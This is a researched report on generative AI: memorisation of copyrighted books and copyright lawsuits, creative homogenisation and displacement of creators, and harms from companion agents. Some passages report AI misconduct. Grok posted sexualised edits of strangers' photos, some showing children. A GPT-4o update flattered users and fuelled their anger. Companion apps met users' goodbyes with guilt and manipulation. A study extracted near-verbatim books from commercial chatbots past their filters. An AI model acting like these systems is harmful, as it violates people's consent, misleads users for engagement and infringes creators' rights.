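Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages or images from its training data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers give it the text that comes just before and calculate the probability that it continues word for word. For a passage of 50 tokens, they multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens:

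p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 98%, it will reproduce the whole passage with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, which is about once in every three attempts. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so the probability of an exact match is practically zero unless the model has memorised the passage.

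Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

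Passages almost never reach that threshold by chance, though it may sound low. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows the share of each of two novels covered by passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models had trained on both books. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta over Llama's training.

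| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

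Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of a whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. It had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of random passages from the researchers' collection of books. An author can therefore infer very little about their own book from a low average. Popular books are at greater risk, probably because websites repeat passages from them. Training choices also matter, as newer Llama models had typically memorised more than older ones of similar size.

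These figures are minimums. With 50 tokens of lead-in text, the test found about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens it found nearly 80%. An exact-match test also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper et al., 2026) later found that many apparent failures were nearly exact copies.

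Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage copying, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial systems running 2025 models, and obtained nearly exact text from all four. Researchers know much less about how often ordinary users receive copied text without asking for it.

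### Does the model itself contain a copy?

If a model contains a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the model also copies the book, whatever they use the model for. Cooper and colleagues conservatively suppose that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order infringing copies destroyed. If a model doesn't contain a copy, an author generally has to show that a particular output infringes.

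Within a week, two European courts gave opposite answers on whether an AI model can itself contain copies of protected works. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*, the judge held that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works". On 11 November, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. GEMA's law firm, RAUE (2026), reports that the court held that memorising song lyrics in a model can amount to reproduction.

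The courts had different evidence as well as different laws. In Munich, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics. In London, Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2025). Image models can memorise too. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion, and recovered near-copies of about 100 of them from the model. Since a model can memorise some works and not others, a court could reasonably find that it contains a copy of one work but not of another.

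The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The order may be difficult to obey because researchers can't yet locate the parameters that hold a memorised work, so Suno might have to retrain the model or withdraw it from Germany.

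None of these cases is over. OpenAI has appealed, the Suno judgment is not final, and Getty has permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026. A ruling from the EU's highest court could settle the matter for Germany, but its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google over the Gemini chatbot, may not do so. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

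The Hungarian case also concerns copying without memorisation, because Gemini can look up a news article and use its text in an answer. Szpunar concluded that this may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the CJEU press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

US courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but he and Cooper call this likely outcome unsatisfying as policy.

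### The case for separating memorisation from infringement

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model can memorise the King James Bible without infringing copyright in most countries. A new story can infringe without repeating a sentence if it takes a novel's distinctive characters and plot. Haviv and colleagues would therefore judge what a model produces rather than what it has memorised.

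They also deny that extracting a passage proves that the model holds a copy. The tester supplies part of the book and knows what to look for. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where software trained on other pictures fills in what the scan lacks. They add that an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key contains all the information in the original, but arguably isn't a copy because nobody can read it.

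Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison is misleading because the model itself generates the missing text, and no second system fills it in. When Cooper and colleagues tested new books, a similar lead-in produced almost nothing from a book the model had never seen, so the missing text must come from the model.

That does not settle the legal question. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model encodes information about its training data, but deny that this information is necessarily a copy in law. Their PDF example works best for passages that take thousands of attempts to extract, and badly for *Harry Potter*, which could be recovered from a few opening words.

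*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a different test, partly because copyright doesn't protect an artist's style. An output would infringe a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. An output could therefore infringe a novel without copying any of its sentences, and a close resemblance could be lawful if other books would have been enough to generate it. The test would be hard to use in court because checking it directly would mean retraining a large model without the disputed work.

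### What the settlements do and don't cover

The largest US copyright settlement over AI was about pirated books, not memorisation. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also stored more than 7 million pirated books (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), and the judge did not excuse that. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement covers Anthropic's past conduct and does not license future training or excuse outputs that copy a book.

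Fair use does not protect all AI training. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its rival Westlaw. The lower court had ruled that way mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. A company whose music generator competes with the songs it trained on might face a similar argument.

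Record companies have both sued AI music generators and made licensing deals with them. In late 2025, Universal Music settled with Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno. Under the Universal deal, Udio planned a licensed service that would keep users' songs on its platform. Warner's deal with Suno lets artists choose whether people may use their names, voices and likenesses in new songs. These agreements provide payment and some control, but a licensed model can memorise a song as easily as an unlicensed one. They also don't give Suno permission to use other rights holders' songs.

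### Copying a person

An agent may need only one photograph to copy someone's likeness, so licensing all of its training data would not protect the person in the photograph. Copyright rarely helps either, because it normally belongs to whoever took the picture. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, note that US publicity rights prevent others from using a person's likeness for commercial gain. Those rights may not help a student whose classmate makes a sexual image to humiliate them, because the classmate is usually not selling anything.

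The risk became obvious on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26. In late December, X let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, the AI system made by its owner, xAI. Users could also reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok would post the edited version publicly. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothing.

Two design choices made this especially harmful. Grok altered strangers' photographs without checking for their consent, and it published the results where the victims and their followers would see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate edited photographs from images made from text alone, so it doesn't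 show how many real people Grok's users targeted.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, although free users could still make images in other ways. Five days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in the following weeks, it still often produced sexualised images, even after they told it that the people had not consented.

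Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, when Grok had been making the images for about two weeks, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Britain also brought into force a law that makes it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

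When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it required consent from living people. To appear in other users' videos, a person had to record their own face and voice, and could then choose who was allowed to use them. But users could generate fictional characters unless the copyright owner objected. After complaints from the film industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 3 October that copyright owners would get controls closer to the opt-in rule for people.

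The opt-in rule for people also had gaps. Videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston appeared although he had not opted in, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained. The rule also didn't cover people who had died. When users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused videos of him at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures opt out. So a family could object only if it knew about the app, and probably only after seeing a video.

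### What each safeguard can stop

The table compares the main safeguards for works and people.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data licence | Unpaid use of the licensed works in training | Memorisation, or misuse of a photograph that a user uploads |
| Output filter | Long exact copies of known works, and sexualised edits of photographs | Many reworded copies, or outputs from a downloaded model without the filter |
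| Consent at the time of use | Use of works and people that the software recognises | Use of a stranger's face that it doesn't recognise |
| Watermark or provenance record | Some attempts to pass off generated media as real | Humiliation by an image that everyone knows is fake |
| Labelling duty | Undisclosed deepfakes from people and companies that obey the law | Anonymous users who ignore it |

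Many artists would rather keep their work out of training than license it, but opting out is unreliable. Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that some web crawlers ignore instructions not to copy a site. An artist also can't find every copy of a picture online or contact every developer, and opting out doesn't affect models already trained on it. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, which works for both licensed and unlicensed material.

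Output filters are better at protecting famous works than private people. A developer can compare an output with a database of novels or song lyrics, but has no database of everyone's face, and building one would create a serious privacy problem. But a filter can block sexualised edits of any photograph of a real person without identifying them, which is roughly the rule X adopted too late. Filters leave memorised works inside the model, so they don't satisfy the Munich court's order to Suno.

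Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent each time someone uses a generator. A singer might allow fans to make private remixes but forbid advertisements and political songs, and an agent would compare each request with those conditions. This gives artists more choice than a single decision about whether to allow training on their work. But the agent has to recognise whose work or likeness is involved and take the user's word about how they will use the result. Sony AI, as a sister company of a major record label, also has an obvious interest in selling permissions.

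Watermarks and provenance records show where a picture came from. A watermark is a signal in the image or sound itself, often too faint for people to notice. A provenance record is signed information attached to the file, such as which program made it and when. A screenshot usually loses the record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. A missing mark doesn't prove a picture is real, because many generators add none.

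The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generators to mark their output so that software can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, and purely personal use is exempt from disclosure. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. They also agreed to ban AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, which addresses the Grok case more directly than a label could.

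Labelling a work as AI-generated doesn't excuse copying. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the court in the Suno case held that complying with the AI Act is no defence to a copyright claim.

Once an image gets past all of these safeguards, the only remaining remedy is to remove it. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. At the rate estimated for Grok, its users could have made more than half a million sexualised images in 48 hours.

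## Do creative agents make work more alike and displace the people who make it?

When people get help from the same language model, each person's work tends to get a little better, but their work also tends to become more alike. Variety falls most when people copy the model's text, and much less when they take its ideas and write the piece themselves. The evidence on displacement is more mixed. Readers often prefer a specialised model's prose to that of trained writers, and some freelancers have lost income, but most AI-generated music has attracted very few real listeners.

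### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

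Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written alone. They also scored 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing.

The stories written with AI access also resembled each other more. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.9 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.7 when they could get five. This rise is substantial because scores in the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from the help but readers get a narrower range of stories.

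Later experiments have mostly found the same loss of diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlier.

A few users can make a collection more varied before many users make it less so. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Let H be the average difference between two pieces by people working alone, A the average difference between two pieces made with the agent, and M the average difference between one piece of each kind. If a fraction *x* of people use the agent, the average difference between any two pieces is

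(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.3 and M is 0.7. Variety rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when a fifth of people use the agent, because their work differs from non-users' work. It drops below 0.60 once more than two-fifths use the agent, and reaches 0.30 when everyone does. An early user may therefore be right that the agent helps them stand out.

Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, then mixed them to simulate different levels of AI use. Variety fell most steeply when the agent wrote the final pieces alone. When the agent suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, stories at full adoption were slightly less varied than without AI, while hypotheses were more varied.

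### What similarity scores miss

Most of these studies use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers then treat two lists as vectors and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

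Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity score above 0.8 is weak evidence of sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, so "time is a river" and "time is a thief" could count as near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

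Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted metaphors about time by content, without using embeddings. Fifteen newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. That is a narrow range, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

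Comparison with human writing supports the claim that creative agents make work more alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on Reddit. The models' plots were consistently more alike, according to both human judges and automatic measures.

### Seventy-three websites

Visual design may have similar problems. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied 73 websites that graduate students made with Lovable, a tool that builds a site from a written description. Each student worked for a different real business, and the grading rewarded original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". Even so, 88% of the sites fell into six visual groups, though other reasonable settings for the analysis gave three to twelve groups.

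The students' satisfaction had no detectable link to how distinctive their sites were. Each student could see their own site but not the other 72. In nine recorded sessions, only 3.4% of the students' spoken judgments were about originality.

The study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that Lovable caused the resemblance. Websites had been growing more alike since about 2007, partly because designers shared software libraries and had to make sites work on mobile phones. AI tools may still spread one culture's habits. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, show models choosing a minimalist layout for a Japanese site, although Japanese websites often have dense pages. They suggest that tools should ask users about such assumptions and offer alternatives before building anything.

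### Why models converge, and what helps

One likely cause of this similarity is training on people's ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour text that a model was already likely to produce, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. If training in effect squares these shares and rescales them to total 100%, the river's share rises to 66% and the weaver's falls to 11%.

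Averaging people's ratings may also make creative agents' work more alike. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals judged AI-made images, videos and designs. They agreed more about whether a piece followed the brief than about whether it looked good. A developer who combines such judgments into one score risks training a model to make inoffensive work that few people love.

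Training data also affect how varied a model's output is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and found that the same method affected diversity differently depending on the data. Jiang and colleagues suspect that rival models resemble each other because companies share data sources or train on other models' output, but companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

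Changing the prompt makes output somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. For stories, Thennal and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor making their word choices more random helped much. Nguyen and colleagues increased variety in most settings by using five models with varied personas.

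People can also restore some variety when they are rewarded for originality. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 400 people write a camera advertisement, half of them with an AI assistant. Some competed for an originality bonus, while others could earn one for technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus made the advertisements more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still more alike than those written without AI. People offered this bonus kept less of the AI's wording, and their advertisements were slightly lower in technical quality.

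### A model trained on one author's books

Fine-tuning can remove a model's generic voice, which also makes the model a stronger competitor to human writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. Both groups imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words, working from the same descriptions and sample excerpts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared passages without knowing which were AI-generated.

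The table shows how often they chose the AI's passage. The shares for prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI version and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned: better writing | 58% | 70% |

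These readers chose the AI's passage slightly less than three times as often as the writer's. The paper expresses the 74% as an odds ratio of 8.16, which may be mistaken for an eightfold preference.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. These figures probably come from the same expert judgments as the earlier paper's, counted by majority vote, so they are probably not independent confirmation. If three readers each choose the AI's passage 58% of the time, it wins a majority 62% of the time. The newer paper adds interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good human writing.

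Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would charge for a manuscript. That figure excludes the work of turning short passages into a coherent book, which the experiment did not test. The writers were also imitating someone else's voice, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to an author's own work. But a detection program that flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so a publisher might not know that it was buying AI-written text.

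Fine-tuning separate models on different authors could make AI writing more varied overall. But it can also make displacement worse, because each model's output would compete with the work of the author it imitates.

### More music than anyone listens to

The streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was receiving more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of new uploads, up from 10,000 a day a year earlier. In November 2025 it had estimated that such tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams, and in January it said that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. On these figures, real people playing AI tracks could account for less than a thousandth of all streams. Deezer is one mid-sized service and sells its detection software to others, so its figures may not describe the whole industry. Some AI music does find an audience, such as that of The Velvet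 Sundown, an AI-generated band that passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025.

Fraudsters use software to play their own tracks and collect royalties. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with taking more than $10 million this way. According to the indictment, he calculated that 1,040 fake accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, earning about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year, at half a cent per play. He allegedly spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that no single song attracted suspicion. Services usually pay royalties from a shared pool, so the money comes from other musicians.

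Honest use of AI can also reduce creators' earnings. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a content platform in which revenue per work is proportional to (p/q)^α, where *p* is the audience for a type of work, *q* is the number of works of that type and α measures how strongly crowding reduces earnings. If α is 0.5 and the number of works quadruples for the same audience, each work earns half as much. In the model, some types of work become oversupplied, while niches are undersupplied because creators who would have served them switch to free AI generation.

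### What has happened to creators' income

Surveys show that many creators are worried about AI, but are a poor measure of lost earnings. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 51% of British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. By contrast, in a survey of 50 creative freelancers by Hopkins and colleagues that same month, 66% reported earning more with AI. The two surveys reached very different people, and respondents can't easily tell whether AI caused a change in their income.

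Records of actual work suggest modest early losses. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork before and after the launch of ChatGPT. In writing and similar occupations, the number of jobs fell by about 2% and monthly earnings by about 5%, relative to work less exposed to AI. A strong record of past work did not protect freelancers. These figures cover only the first months after the launch, when models were far weaker, so they are weak evidence about losses in 2026.

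The effects also depend on who uses the tools. Boussioux and colleagues cite a study in which artists on an art platform increased the market value of their work by adopting image generators. Chaimanowong cites another study in which creators who did not use AI lost the most viewers' attention. Average income could therefore hold steady while some people lose their livelihoods.

### Safety failure or market effect?

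Jiang and colleagues call the loss of variety a long-term safety risk, because people who keep reading similar answers may come to think alike. The harm falls on the public, and no single user can see it, as with the students and their websites. Testing outputs one at a time won't reveal the harm, just as testing one trading agent won't reveal that hundreds would sell on the same false report. The loss of variety may also be hard to reverse. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work stayed more alike after they stopped using AI.

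The opposing argument is that sameness and displacement are ordinary results of cheap production. Websites converged without AI, and customers often prefer typical designs at first sight. A company that replaces an illustrator with an image generator may be getting what it wanted, with no malfunction to repair. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, that whether AI narrows culture depends on how people and machines work together.

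The case for treating sameness as a safety problem is stronger than the case for treating displacement as one. Developers can measure how alike their products' outputs are across many users, and they control the training, prompts and defaults that affect this similarity. Users who want original work but unknowingly get the model's default style have received a defective product. Creators' lost income is mainly a market effect, and making an agent more reliable could increase the losses. Protecting creators therefore depends more on copyright, contracts and royalty rules, especially where a company has trained the competing model on their books.

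## How can a companion agent harm the person who uses it?

A companion agent can harm its user by agreeing with false or dangerous beliefs, by pressing them to keep talking, or by becoming a comfort they struggle to do without. It can also cause grief when its maker changes it or shuts it down. Much of this harm builds up over weeks or months of messages that look harmless one at a time. Experiments show that flattery and manipulative replies to a user's goodbye affect people in the short term. Evidence that companions cause lasting loneliness or dependence is weaker, and many users say the agents help them.

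### Why single messages reveal so little

A companion agent can harm a user through replies that are each sensible on their own. For example, if a user says every Friday for three months that she is too tired to see her friends, and the companion always replies that an evening of rest will do her good, it has helped her drift away from them. A moderator who reads only one of these replies will find nothing wrong with it.

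In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Removing pure role-play left 114 chat histories. People marked each user message for 14 behaviours that may be signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. They recorded harm separately, and only if the conversation linked it to the agent.

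At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 histories, or 10.5%. In the table, the most common behaviours are also the mildest.

| Behaviour | Histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treats the agent as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shares details of private life | 35 |
| Trusts the agent's personal advice | 22 |
| Depends on the agent for comfort | 16 |
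| Lets the agent judge emotional matters | 13 |
| Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 |

One user counted in the top row had asked the agent about its life as a spy, which does not seem to be a symptom. The more intense cases came from a few people, and five histories contained 61% of all the marked messages. One woman treated her companion as a romantic partner and felt guilty for spending too little time with it. She had earlier told the companion that it had helped keep her alive.

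The study can't show that reliance caused the harm, or how either develops over time. Among participants whose chats had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning less than about three hours.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours, and at least one set-up did so satisfactorily for 12 of them. But a fifth of the messages in each test contained the behaviour, far more than in ordinary chats. Suppose a detector catches 80% of messages that show dependence on the agent and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test like this one, 80% of its flags would be correct. Across all the donated chats, where about 1.4% of user messages showed dependence, only about 19% of its flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to repeated patterns rather than to single messages.

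### Agreement that feels like support

People tend to like being agreed with, so a product trained on its users' approval can become too agreeable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

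OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same user approval that had helped cause it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training can also make a model more sycophantic.

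*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again.

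These effects are causal, but the experiments measured people's intentions just after a brief exchange, not what they did in the following months. The results suggest that users have trouble noticing the problem, since they preferred the version that gave them worse guidance.

### Pressure to stay

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of the most downloaded apps did when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o posed as the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

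Companion apps replied to 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with emotional pressure. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a new selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. Five of the six apps used such pressure. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, which is a company legally committed to a social purpose.

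De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative goodbyes increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. This is good evidence that the replies caused the increase, but people normally write very little after saying goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase may be only a few messages. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not even benefit the company.

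The audit doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. A model could have learned clingy farewells from fiction, or from training that favoured longer chats. The heaviest users probably face the most pressure. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of chats overall, but in more than half of some of the longest ones.

### What trials show about loneliness and dependence

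People are emotionally dependent on an agent when they rely on it for comfort so much that they feel distressed without it or neglect other relationships. In the most detailed trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

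The clearest causal result is that people given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people who typed. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference must come from the design.

The result that attracted most concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to chat for longer. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

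Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those given either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, by about 0.03 to 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with heavy use. Although people were assigned at random, the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because voice made people chat for longer. If long chats are harmful, comparing people with equal chat times leaves out the harm voice does by prolonging them.

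People assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but, unexpectedly, less dependent on it than people who could talk about anything they liked. Among heavy users, dependence was more strongly linked to non-personal conversations than to personal ones. People who ask a chatbot for advice on everything may come to rely on it even if they share few feelings with it.

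Some people fared worse than others, though these are also correlations:

- **Dependence** was higher among people who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. It was also higher among older participants.
- **Loneliness** was higher among people who attach strongly to others and among those who avoid their own emotions.
- **Time with other people** was lower among women than men by the end of the month.

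During the month-long trial, average loneliness fell slightly, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. Its participants were also not typical companion users, since their average age was 40 and 72% had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about lonely teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

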